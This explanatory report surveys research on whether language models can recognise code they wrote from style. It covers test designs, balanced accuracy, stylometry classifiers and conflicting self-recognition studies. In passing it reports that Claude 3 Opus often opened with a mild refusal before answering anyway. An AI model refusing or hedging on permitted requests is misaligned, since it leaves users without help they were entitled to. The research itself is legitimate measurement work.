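# Whether language models can recognise code they wrote or edited from its style

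## What it means for a model to recognise its own code

Self-recognition is a language model's ability to tell its own output from that of other models or people. Researchers have studied it mostly in prose, such as summaries and chat answers, and have recently begun to study it in code. Language models now write and review programs, so a model may well review its own code without anyone having planned it.

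Suppose a developer asks a coding model to fix a bug in a shared repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their change history. The same model wrote one of the files, `parser.py`, three weeks earlier in a colleague's session, but no header or comment in the file records this. The question is whether the model can tell, when it reads the file, that the code is its own.

The model cannot recognise its code by remembering the session in which it wrote it. A language model works from its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its context window, which is the text in front of it during a session. Writing `parser.py` did not change the weights, and the colleague's request, the drafts and the finished file were lost from the context window when the session closed. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, starts with a fresh context window, according to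 the company's *How Claude remembers your project*. Anthropic's engineers also wrote, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

### Four routes to knowing

The model could still find out that it wrote the file, in one of four ways.

1. Style. The code may show habits that the model would show if it wrote the file again, and the model may pick up on the match.
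2. Training memory, meaning what the weights retain of texts and repositories seen in training. For `parser.py` this route is closed, because the model finished its training before it wrote the file. It opens for a later model whose training data include the repository.
3. Records around the file, such as the messages that developers attach to each saved change (a "commit"). In an older version of Claude Code's settings, Anthropic listed a byline naming Claude as co-author of commits, which the tool added unless the user switched it off.
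4. Notes that earlier sessions left for later ones. Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions, `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of every session, and it also keeps an "auto memory" of notes that the model writes for itself.

A model's notes are a patchy record of which code it wrote. Anthropic describes auto memory as holding mostly build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences, and the model does not save something in every session. By default, the notes are also stored in the user's home directory, so anything the model wrote down while working on `parser.py` would be on the colleague's machine, not the developer's. A project's `CLAUDE.md` is stored in the repository, but it records authorship only if someone has added it. These tools are changing. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and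 curates memories for future ones.

In this report, a model recognises its own code only if it identifies the code by its style. A commit byline may show who wrote a file, but a human reader or a rival company's model could use it just as well, without any familiarity with the code. Tests of recognition from style therefore have to exclude other evidence of authorship, usually by showing the model only a programming task and some code that solves it.

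To match code against its own habits, a model needs some idea of those habits, which has to come from training. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that training data contain both human and machine text, along with comparisons between the two. A model could therefore have learned a general description of how Claude writes without remembering any file that Claude wrote. Using that description to recognise code counts as recognition from style, although the description may be out of date or may fit a different model.

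### Whose code counts as its own

"Its own code" can mean code written in the same session, by the same model version, by the same family of models, or by any AI. In practice, code can easily count as the model's own in one of these senses but not in another.

In the narrowest sense, a model's own code is code written in the same session, and style is very unlikely to identify it. Two sessions of one model version run on the same weights and will write in the same manner if they receive the same request, so style could at most show that this version wrote the file. Records and notes are needed to tell whether the file came from this session's predecessor or from another copy working for a stranger.

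Most research defines "self" as the same model version. St. Amand and colleagues tabulated five earlier studies, and all five used this definition. One study compared the model's own text only with human text, two only with text from other models, and two with both. This matters because a model that separates its own text from human text may have detected only that a machine wrote one of the samples, which is the widest meaning of "own" and much easier to detect.

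Even under the same name, the model that judges the code may not be the same version that wrote it. In *Style, Not Self*, the most direct study of the question on code, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) used commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies hosting the models. They collected the code in March 2026 and ran some of the recognition tests in September under the same model names. They warn that updates in between could have affected the comparison.

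Recognising a model family's code is harder still, because models from the same laboratory can write differently. On the short Python exercises that Barkhordar and Thapa used, Claude Haiku 4.5 put a docstring (a description in quotation marks at the top of a function) in 98% of its solutions, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 257. A model that relied on the rule "Claude writes docstrings" would fail to recognise nearly all of Opus 4.6's solutions. Yet knowledge of the family is all a model can have about a member released after its own training, because none of that member's code existed for it to learn from.

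### One function in two styles

The two short functions below, invented for illustration, show these cues. Both return the longest word in a list, the earlier word if two tie for longest, and `None` if the list is empty.

```python
def longest_word(words: list[str]) -> str | None:
    """Return the longest word, or None if the list is empty."""
    # An empty list has no longest word
    if not words:
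        return None

    longest = words[0]
    for candidate in words[1:]:
        # Strict comparison keeps the earlier word on a tie
        if len(candidate) > len(longest):
            longest = candidate
    return longest
```

```python
def longest_word(ws):
    return max(ws, key=len, default=None)
```

The most obvious difference is length. Not counting the blank line, one version has eleven lines and the other has two. Only the long version has a docstring and comments. The two comments are the lines that start with `#`, which Python ignores and which are there only for the reader. The annotations `list[str]` and `str | None` are type hints, which declare what the function takes and returns, but the program runs the same without them. The names `candidate` and `longest` describe what they hold, while `ws` is an abbreviation that the reader has to work out. The blank line after the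 check for an empty list is a minor formatting choice.

These are surface cues that a simple script could count. The functions also differ in structure, which removing the comments will not change. The long one loops through the list explicitly, while the short one calls Python's built-in `max`.

Barkhordar and Thapa applied this distinction by normalising code, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but loses its comments, docstrings, type hints, local names and individual formatting. Their program renames local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on. It would leave the short function in the pair above nearly untouched and cut the long one to eight lines, still four times the length of the short one. They also show a real function by GPT-5 that checks whether all the tuples (fixed sequences of values) in a collection have equal length. Normalisation removes its docstring and comment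 and renames `target_len` to `v3`, but keeps the loop and the special handling of an empty collection.

Code carries measurable traces of the model that wrote it, but none of the cues identifies a model by itself, and how useful a cue is depends on who else could have written the code. On the same exercises, GPT-5 wrote a docstring every time it returned code, while Grok 4 Fast did so in 17% of cases. A docstring is therefore decent evidence for GPT-5 over Grok 4 Fast, but it is no evidence for GPT-5 over Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also wrote one every time.

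### Three kinds of test

Researchers put the question to models in three main forms.

In a pairwise test, the model sees two samples and must pick the one it wrote, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Barkhordar and Thapa showed the model a programming task and two solutions, A and B, in random order. They told it that one solution was its own and the other came from a different language model. They asked it to judge by coding style, conventions and its typical approach, and accepted only a single letter in reply. They left out pairs with identical solutions, which would be impossible to tell apart. St. Amand and colleagues ran a similar test on code, summaries, open-ended conversation and answers to safety-related questions. They showed every pair twice, with the order reversed, so that favouring the first position would not improve a model's score.

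In an individual test, the model sees one sample and must judge whether it wrote that sample. This is closer to the case of `parser.py`, where the model has no second version for comparison and no guarantee that it wrote any of the code it sees. The prompt wording varies between studies in ways that could matter. St. Amand and colleagues told the model that half of the samples in the pool were its own. Barkhordar and Thapa gave no such figure, and the true share was one third because each model saw all of its own solutions and all those of two other models.

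In the naming task, a judge sees two solutions, learns the names of the two models that wrote them, and must say which solution a given model wrote. The judge may be a third model or one of the two authors, but the question always refers to the authors by name. Success takes two abilities, telling the styles apart and attaching the right name to each, and a judge can have one without the other. To check for this, Barkhordar and Thapa asked the same judge about some pairs twice, once for each author. A judge that picks a different solution each time has answered consistently, which random guessing would do on only half of the pairs. If a judge keeps answering consistently but with the names swapped, its accuracy falls far below 50%, which is a sign that it can tell the styles apart but is wrong about which model writes in which style.

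The prompt for the naming task can also easily give away the answer. In an early version, Barkhordar and Thapa listed the two authors in the same order as their solutions, so the first name always belonged to solution A. Judges scored between 86% and 99% in eight of the ten runs with that prompt. The order of the names alone could produce such scores, so the researchers discarded the runs and randomised the order of the names separately from that of the solutions.

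The sample can also appear in different places. St. Amand and colleagues put it either in the user's message, as material from outside, or in the conversation as though the model had just said it. A file that a coding model opens in a repository is more like outside material, and so are the samples in Barkhordar and Thapa's tests. However, those samples were all in Python and averaged between 7 and 20 lines, depending on the model. They are far shorter than a typical source file and so give a model less style to recognise.

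### Balanced accuracy

Scoring an individual test is less simple than counting correct answers. Models differ in their response policy, that is, in how ready they are to claim or deny authorship whatever they see, and a plain count rewards whichever policy happens to suit the mix of samples. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore report balanced accuracy:

BA = ½[P(yes | own) + P(no | other)]

Here P(yes | own) is the share of its own samples that the model labels as its own, and P(no | other) is the share of other models' samples that it labels as not its own. Each counts for half of the score, regardless of how many samples of each kind the test contains.

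Suppose a test has 300 samples, of which 100 are the model's own. A model that always answers "no" gets all 200 of the other samples right and all 100 of its own wrong. Its raw accuracy is 200 out of 300, or 66.7%, which could be mistaken for some ability to recognise its own code. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on each group, is ½(0 + 1), or 50%, which is chance. Any model that ignores the code and says "yes" to a fraction p of the samples also scores 50%, because P(yes | own) is p, P(no | other) is 1 − p, and their mean is one half whatever p is.

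The table adds two invented models that do have some ability, to show how the scores behave on the same 300 samples.

| Answers | "Yes" to own | "Yes" to others' | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Some ability, cautious | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Some ability, eager to claim | 90% | 70% | 50% | 60% |

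Both able models answer "yes" to their own code 20 percentage points more often than to other code, so they have the same balanced accuracy. Their raw accuracy differs by ten points, and on that measure both score below the model that ignores the code. Raw accuracy was also misleading in Barkhordar and Thapa's individual test, where GPT-5 did not answer "yes" to any of 1,668 items. Its raw accuracy was between 61% and 66%, with refusals counted as errors, but its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%.

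St. Amand and colleagues guard against the same problem by weighting a model's own samples and everyone else's at 50% each, which gives the same formula. Some samples may still be more familiar than others to a model that answers "no" to everything, but yes-or-no answers would not show this. Barkhordar and Thapa acknowledge this limit and suggest that graded confidence, or the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer, could reveal such differences. A balanced accuracy of 50% therefore shows that a model's answers carry no information about authorship, but the model may still have such information.

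## How much a program reveals about the model that wrote it

A language model can recognise its own code from style only if that code differs measurably from what other models would write. Researchers look for such differences by training a classifier, a separate program, on code samples with known authors and then using it to predict who wrote new ones. If even a simple classifier usually identifies the right model, the code contains evidence of its author. A failure is less conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed on the same code.

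Code stylometry, the statistical analysis of coding style, began with human programmers. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues (2015) attributed C and C++ programs from Google's Code Jam contest to 1,600 people with 92% accuracy, according to the survey of earlier work in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025). The 2015 study used features such as the length of names and the shape of the syntax tree, which is the nested structure a compiler derives from the code.

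Researchers had reason to expect that language models would be harder to tell apart than human programmers. Bisztray and colleagues point out that models learn from overlapping collections of public code and can imitate a wide range of styles, including each other's. But researchers can collect as many samples from a model as they can pay for, whereas most human programmers leave only a limited number, as Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) note in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*.

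### A simple classifier, step by step

Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple classifier on the Python solutions that they also showed to language models. The classifier first extracts every run of two to five consecutive characters from each program, including spaces and punctuation. The text `(ws)` from the short function above yields `(w`, `ws`, `s)`, `(ws`, `ws)` and `(ws)`. The classifier needs no definition of a docstring, because the run `"""` appears wherever there is one, just as `-> ` appears with a type hint for the returned value.

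The classifier then gives each run a value in each program, using a formula called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its textbook form, the value of run s in program d is:

tf-idf(s, d) = tf(s, d) × ln(N / df(s))

Here tf(s, d) is the number of times s occurs in d, N is the number of programs in the collection, and df(s) is the number of them that contain s. The logarithm gives less weight to runs that appear in many programs. If there are 1,000 programs and all of them contain `def `, its value is ln(1000/1000), or zero, however often it occurs. If 500 programs contain `"""`, each occurrence adds ln 2, or 0.69. The long version of `longest_word` contains it twice, at the start and end of the docstring, so its value there is 1.39. If only 100 programs contain `-> `, its single occurrence in that function adds ln 10, or 2.30. Software packages vary the formula slightly,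 for example by rescaling the values so that long programs do not dominate.

The last component is a logistic regression, which adds up the values and converts the sum into a probability that the target model wrote the program:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x terms are the TF-IDF values. The fitting procedure chooses the constant b and the coefficients w so that the probability is high for the target's programs and low for everyone else's. A run counts as evidence for the target if its coefficient is positive and against it if negative. Ignoring all other runs, suppose b is −2 and the coefficients are 1.2 for `"""` and 0.5 for `-> `. For the long function, z is −2 + 1.2 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 2.30, or about 0.8, and the probability is 69%. The short function contains neither run, so z is −2 and the probability is 12%. With more than two candidate authors, the classifier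 computes one sum for each and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 100%.

Barkhordar and Thapa split the tasks into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been the test set. They kept all solutions to a task in the same group, so the classifier could not benefit from having seen other solutions to a test task. To match the pairwise test, they gave it two solutions to the same task and attributed the higher-scoring one to the target model. It was right 74% to 100% of the time, depending on which two models had written the solutions, and it still beat chance for most pairs of models after normalisation.

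Character counts and a weighted sum are therefore enough to separate many pairs of models, even on very short functions.

### Longer programs and more candidates

Bisztray and colleagues built a collection of C programs called LLM-AuthorBench to see whether this holds for other languages and more closely related models. They wrote 300 task templates, such as sorting an array of a given size with bubble sort, and filled in the blanks to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models wrote programs for these tasks, for a total of 32,000 programs. The researchers checked that the programs compiled and removed exact duplicates, but kept programs that differed only in names, formatting or comments, since those differences are part of a model's style.

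Their classifier, CodeT5-Authorship, is a modified version of CodeT5+, a code model with 770 million parameters. CodeT5+ has an encoder, which turns text into numbers, and a decoder, which writes new text. They removed the decoder because attribution doesn't require writing text. The encoder reads the first 512 tokens (words, symbols or fragments of them) and produces a list of numbers for each. Two added layers convert the first token's list, which also reflects the other tokens, into a probability for each candidate author. They trained the classifier on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest.

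CodeT5-Authorship distinguished programs written by GPT-4.1 from those written by GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Among five models from different companies (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), it reached 95.40%, where guessing would give 20%. DeepSeek-V3 was the hardest to identify, and CodeT5-Authorship correctly attributed 723 of that model's 800 test programs. High accuracy does not require a large neural network. XGBoost, a method that combines hundreds of small decision trees, reached 90.80% on the same five models after 57 seconds of training.

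It is unclear how much of this is style. Each template produced about 13 tasks, and if tasks from one template appeared in both the training and the test programs, a classifier could do well partly by learning how each model responds to that template. Bisztray and colleagues did try new templates, with programs collected directly from OpenAI, and report that the classifier attributed programs to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 99% and 100% confidence, but a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong attribution.

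The follow-up on JavaScript deals with this better. Tihanyi and colleagues gave twenty models 250 tasks for server programs, such as a URL shortener with its own database. They collected ten answers per task from each model, for a total of 50,000 programs. They then tested a five-way classifier on 500 more programs, written for tasks that were not in the training data. Its accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points, so it had learned something that carries over to new tasks.

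They also produced altered versions of every program. Minifying removes whitespace, comments and formatting, while mangling replaces names with short ones. The table gives the accuracy of their classifier, CodeT5-JSA, and of a logistic regression on TF-IDF values. The regression is like the one described above, but it used at most 400 whole tokens instead of character runs.

| Candidates | Guessing | CodeT5-JSA, original | CodeT5-JSA, mangled | Logistic regression, original | Logistic regression, mangled |
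|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT models | 20% | 95.8% | 90.0% | 80.4% | 76.9% |
| 10 models | 10% | 93.6% | 89.7% | 73.8% | 71.6% |
| 20 models | 5% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 56.4% | 53.7% |

The study's abstract reports a higher accuracy for twenty models, 88.5%. Numerical precision may explain the difference. Training took 958 minutes at full precision and 111 minutes at lower precision, which reduced accuracy by one to three points. The detailed results list the shorter time, so their lower figure may come from the lower-precision version.

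Tihanyi and colleagues report 91% accuracy on minified code. They do not break this down by number of candidate models, because the results were nearly identical to those for mangled code. The 91% must come from a test with fewer than twenty candidates, since accuracy on mangled code from twenty models was 83.6%. They list a separate training time for each version of the code, which suggests that they trained a new classifier on each. If so, the results show that altered code still carries signs of which model wrote it, but a classifier trained only on ordinary code might not detect them.

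Models from the same family are harder to tell apart than models from different companies. BERT, an older general-purpose text encoder, scored 97.9% on five models from different companies and 90.2% on five GPT models. Most of its errors within the GPT family were between variants of one release, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Guessing would score only 20%, so BERT could usually identify the exact model from its code, as well as the company behind it. Most studies use "self" to mean the exact model.

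Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, separated training and test data more cleanly. They had DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT solve 2,869 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, in Python, Java, C and Go, and kept 228 problems out of training for use in testing. Their classifier averaged 92.72% at identifying which of the four models wrote code without comments, and 98.38% when the code had comments.

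Their method tries to subtract the task from the program. An encoder turns the program into a list of 768 numbers, h_base. A small network estimates the part of those numbers that any model's solution to the task would share, h_com, and the classifier uses only the remainder:

h_spec = h_base − h_com

Training rewards the system for naming the right author from h_spec and for producing similar values of h_com when different models solve the same task. On Java without comments, h_com alone gave 24.89% accuracy, no better than guessing among four models, so it contained almost no information about the author. h_spec gave 93.17%. h_base, with nothing subtracted, gave 92.65%, so separating style from task added only about half a percentage point, and an ordinary encoder can find the signal without it.

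### Which features carry the signal

Some of the differences were easy to see in the test by Guo and colleagues. ChatGPT wrote the longest programs and Qwen the shortest, by median number of lines. Claude tended to use longer names. In Java, where the convention is `wordCount`, DeepSeek and Qwen used `word_count` more often than ChatGPT and Claude did. ChatGPT commented least and put more of its comments at the end of a line of code, while Claude and DeepSeek mostly put comments on their own lines.

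Even a trivial program can show the habits of the model that wrote it. Bisztray and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for a C program that prints one sentence. The two programs have the same code, but GPT-4o explained the print statement and the return value in comments, while GPT-4.1 explained neither.

Comments are the easiest evidence to remove. The table shows how much worse classifiers did without them in the two studies that measured this directly. The C results come from Bisztray and colleagues, and the others from Guo and colleagues, whose classifier is called DCAN.

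| Code and candidates | Classifier | With comments | Without comments | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, two GPT models | CodeBERT | 95.31% | 93.68% | 1.6 |
| C, two GPT models | XGBoost | 92.2% | 89.7% | 2.5 |
| C, two GPT models | BERT | 94.75% | 91.62% | 3.1 |
| C, five models | BERT | 92.65% | 85.45% | 7.2 |
| Four languages, four models | DCAN | 98.38% | 92.72% | 5.7 |
| Python only, four models | DCAN | 98.24% | 85.28% | 13.0 |

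Bisztray and colleagues conclude that removing comments lowers accuracy by only two to three points. That holds when the classifier chooses between two models, but the drop is larger with five. BERT was the only classifier they tested on five models with comments removed, so the effect on their best classifier is unknown. The drop on Python is larger still, with wrong answers rising from about 2% to about 15%.

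Guo and colleagues asked each model for one solution with comments and another without, then removed any comments left in the second. Their figures therefore compare two sets of programs whose code may also differ, rather than the same programs with and without comments. Since every model was told to comment in the first set, the gain there must come from how the models comment rather than whether they do.

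Most of the evidence of which model wrote a program remains after its comments are removed, but studies disagree about which features provide it. Tihanyi and colleagues argue that it is in the program's deeper structure. They compared programs from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini on three measures of similarity, each scored from 0 to 1. For dataflow, or how values pass between variables, the typical similarity was 0.40 between programs by the same model and 0.19 between programs by different models. For short sequences of tokens, the figures were 0.25 and 0.04 respectively. They call dataflow the clearest signal, but the gap between same-model and different-model similarity is about 0.2 on both measures.

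A classifier may identify the model behind mangled code without following the program's logic, because mangling normally leaves text strings, library calls and operators in place for it to count. The logistic regression in the JavaScript study did little more than count tokens, yet mangling lowered its accuracy by less than three points when distinguishing twenty models. Bisztray and colleagues found that no structural measure of C code, such as nesting depth, changed the accuracy of their simpler classifiers by more than about 0.4 points. The safest reading is that the signal is spread over many partly redundant cues, so a classifier can lose one kind and still use the rest.

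### Where the accuracy falls

Each of these programs was a fresh answer to a single prompt and had one author, which makes attribution easier than in a working repository, where a source file may have several authors and follow a house style. Prompts alone can also change a model's style. Barkhordar and Thapa used three sets of exercises, and their instructions for two of them asked for descriptive names and for docstrings or comments. They say these instructions made the models' styles more alike.

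Programs written for short, simple tasks also show less of a model's style. In the study by Guo and colleagues, accuracy was 85.4% on easy problems in mathematics and logic, compared with 90.0% on hard ones, perhaps because easy problems have standard solutions that every model writes in much the same way. A longer file should therefore contain more evidence, but the benefit may shrink as length increases. On C programs from five models, the DeBERTa-V3 encoder scored 94.25% when given 512 tokens and 94.15% when given 2,048.

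The classifiers can also only assign a program to one of the candidates they were trained on, so a program by a newer model or by a person will go to whichever candidate it resembles most. Both Bisztray and colleagues and Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also did not test what happens if someone edits a program to imitate another author's style. Bisztray and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Quiring and colleagues in which such edits misled two leading classifiers of human-written code in 99% of attempts.

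High accuracy can also be misleading when most of the code comes from one source. For a competition on machine-written code, Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a standard classifier on data that was 88.4% human code, with the rest from ten model families. It was 88.4% accurate, but its macro-F1 was only 0.086.

F1 combines two measures for each author: the share of programs credited to that author that the author actually wrote, and the share of the author's programs that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average over all authors, so rare ones count as much as common ones. A classifier that always answered "human" would also be 88.4% accurate, but with eleven possible answers its macro-F1 would be about 0.085. The trained classifier had apparently learned to do little more than answer "human". Giving the rare families more weight in training raised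 macro-F1 to 0.345, which is still poor.

The hardest test so far is *AICD Bench*, by Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026). It has two million code samples in nine programming languages, including code from 77 models in eleven families. One task is to identify which model family wrote a piece of code, or whether a human did. The best classifier, the encoder ModernBERT, reached a macro-F1 of 32.84 on a scale from 0 to 100, where random answers scored 5.69. Logistic regression on TF-IDF values, which separated pairs of models so well on short Python exercises, scored 5.45.

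These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Macro-F1 is a harsher measure than accuracy on unbalanced data, each family contains, on average, six or seven quite different models, and Orel and colleagues did not tune their classifiers for the best score. Their logistic regression also used words and short phrases, separated at spaces and compressed into 500 features, which discards much of the punctuation and spacing that character runs preserve. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the near-perfect results depend on a short list of candidates and on test programs that closely resemble the training programs.

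ModernBERT recognised 99.6% of human code and 80.7% of OpenAI's, but only 17.9% of Gemini's and 7.0% of DeepSeek's. OpenAI's family contained just two closely related models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which probably made its code easier to recognise. The classifier often mistook Gemini's code for that of Gemma, another Google family. The StarCoder family was trained heavily on open-source repositories, and the classifier labelled almost half of its code as human.

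The classifiers were also less accurate on new models from families they had been trained on. Averaged over all the classifiers, macro-F1 was 14.9 for models seen in training and 4.6 for unseen ones. Many of the classifiers were poor to begin with, so the average is a weak guide to how the best one performed. But the drop is consistent with the difference in docstrings between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

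Accuracy fell less when the programming language was unfamiliar. When Guo and colleagues trained on three languages without comments and tested on the fourth, accuracy was 90.3% for C, 84.9% for Java and 83.9% for Go, but only 69.7% for Python, whose syntax differs most from the others. With comments, accuracy on Python was 93.5%. Models evidently explain their code in much the same way in every language.

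### What a classifier has that a model lacks

These results don't show that a language model can use the signal when asked who wrote a program. A classifier gets thousands of labelled samples and learns from the labels which cues distinguish the candidates. Bisztray and colleagues estimate that about 2,000 programs per model would have been enough for their five-way results. A language model asked the same question without labelled samples has only what it learned about styles in training, which a classifier's score doesn't measure.

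Orel and colleagues asked two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, to name the model family behind each program in a 5% sample of their data. Both scored between 5.37 and 5.54, whether or not the prompt told them to reason first. Always giving the most common answer would score about the same. This is weak evidence about self-recognition, since the models had to choose among twelve answers and even trained classifiers did badly. But ModernBERT scored 32.84 on the full data, so the programs did contain some signal about which family wrote them.

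Language models attribute code more accurately when they have reference samples to compare it with. Bisztray and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Choi and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 one sample from each of more than 500 human programmers and asked it to attribute new code, which it did correctly 65% to 69% of the time. This shows that a model can match programs by style without further training. The result may not carry over to code written by models, though, and a model that opens `parser.py` usually has no such reference sample.

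## Why tests of self-recognition disagree

Researchers testing self-recognition, mostly on prose, have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same model. They disagree partly because they ran the tests differently, and partly because models tend to identify the better-looking text as their own, which is easily mistaken for recognition.

### Opposite findings in 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (a small open model from Meta) with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers took 1,000 articles from each of two news collections and matched the punctuation and capital letters of the models' summaries to the human ones. They showed each pair of summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence in its answer. This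 was necessary because reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were all best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of either GPT model, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three, so models that picked the better summary as their own would have produced much the same pattern. But GPT-4 found Llama 2's summaries no easier to tell from its own than GPT-3.5's, which doesn't fit that explanation because Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-3.5.

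When GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time, it very rarely said that it had written any of them, including its own, but it was still the only one of the three models with meaningful accuracy on single summaries. Panickssery and colleagues could detect this accuracy because they used the probability that the model gave to "yes", not just its final answer. Suppose GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 3% for its own summary and 1% for another model's. It would answer "no" both times, but its score for the two would be 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 75%.

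The positive result did not hold across tasks. Panickssery and colleagues mention a 2023 test with pairs of ten-sentence fables, in which GPT-3.5 was more accurate than GPT-4 and GPT-4 scored below 50%. Laine and colleagues (2024) compared models' text only with human text, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a newer test that draws on Laine and colleagues' work. The model continues a text from its first 128 characters, and the researchers pair its continuation with the original human one. A model could pass just by spotting which continuation is machine-written.

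Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, compared models only with other models and found no consistent self-recognition in any of the ten they tested. Each model wrote questions, modelled on the security questions a bank might ask, whose answers should help it tell itself from other models. One question asked the respondent to pick any person, object or concept and describe three of its powers, on the theory that a model might predict its own choice. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company, showed each model two, three or five of the rest, and asked it to choose its own.

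In the two-answer test, some models chose their own answer more than half the time, but others scored well below 50%. Command R+ scored 37% in one set of comparisons, which is too low for guessing, so it must have been responding to some difference between the answers but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Davidson and colleagues found that weaker models regularly chose stronger models' answers, in an order that resembled a public ranking of model ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The overall pattern barely changed when they asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship.

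The researchers also paired answers to different questions and hid the questions. Many models' scores moved towards 50%, as expected if the models had been judging quality, because answers to unrelated questions are hard to rank. But the styles of such answers are also harder to compare, so the result does not rule out recognition.

Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal before answering anyway. These openings helped both models recognise their own answers. When answers were limited to 100 words, Opus picked its own answer 62% of the time if it had no such opening, 82% if it had an introductory remark and 75% if it had a refusal. The figures for Llama 3 70B were 67%, 80% and 88%. Code files normally contain no such remarks. But both models also beat chance without them, so the negative conclusion describes the ten models as a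 group better than it describes these two.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the last stage of training, in which models learn to produce answers that people rate highly. A model might then treat any such answer as the kind it writes, even one it could not have written. If raters hired by different companies like similar answers, models from those companies would also agree on which answer is best. They present this as a conjecture and had no objective measure of answer quality to test it with.

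St. Amand and colleagues use "quality heuristic" to mean a model's tendency to claim the better-looking text as its own. With code, this could easily pass for recognition. A judge that thinks documented code is better would claim the long, documented version of `longest_word` over the short one, whichever model had written it. It would be right only if it had written the documented version.

### Credit for the famous models

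In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, on creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500. Every model then judged all of the texts, both by saying whether it had written each one and by choosing each one's author from a list of all ten models.

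When the models chose from the list, their accuracy was between 10% and 11% at both text lengths, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. They attributed 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40%. Five of the ten models named themselves at least once on the short texts, and four did so on the long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself.

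When asked "Who are you?", most of the models identified their own family correctly. Nine did so every time, while GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half of its answers. Bai and colleagues also read the reasoning that four of the models produced before choosing an author. It often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as the top tier and associated good writing with them. If this reasoning reflects how the models chose, perceived quality influenced their choices here too, but it led them to pick a famous name, which was only sometimes their own.

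Missing or false beliefs about models also hindered recognition. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name because, as far as it knew, OpenAI had not released such a model. It also attributed a text to Claude partly because the text used the phrase "not merely X but Y". That phrase was a real habit of the actual author, Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the 500-word collection.

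The yes-or-no test is harder to interpret because a model with some ability to recognise its own texts can still score below one that always answers "no", as in the earlier 300-sample example. Mean accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and Bai and colleagues compare these figures with the 90% that a model would get by always answering "no". But a model that said "yes" to half of its own texts and a quarter of everyone else's would have a raw accuracy of 72.5%. Its F1 for recognising its own texts would be about 27%, which is within the range that Bai and colleagues found, since none of their models reached 30%. Its balanced accuracy would be 62.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

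An F1 above 10%, which they treat as the random level, is not evidence of recognition either, because a model that claimed every text would score about 18%. The yes-or-no results mostly reflect how readily each model claims a text. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed one, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of them. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that it should lean towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". Barkhordar and Thapa later saw the same pattern on code, where GPT-5 claimed none of the samples it was shown.

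Bai and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail at self-recognition. They have strong evidence that models can't name which of ten authors wrote a text, and telling the models in advance that one of the ten had written each text made little difference. They have much weaker evidence that a model can't tell its own text from another's when it doesn't have to name the author.

### The same models under different tests

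St. Amand and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by giving the same models several versions of the test. They used 250 prompts: 50 coding problems from the BigCodeBench collection, 50 articles to summarise, 100 requests from real chats and 50 safety-related questions. One coding problem asks for a Python function that splits a table file into smaller files and shuffles the lines in each. Twenty-one models from seven companies answered the prompts and then judged the answers. Three of them judged both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 24 judges in all.

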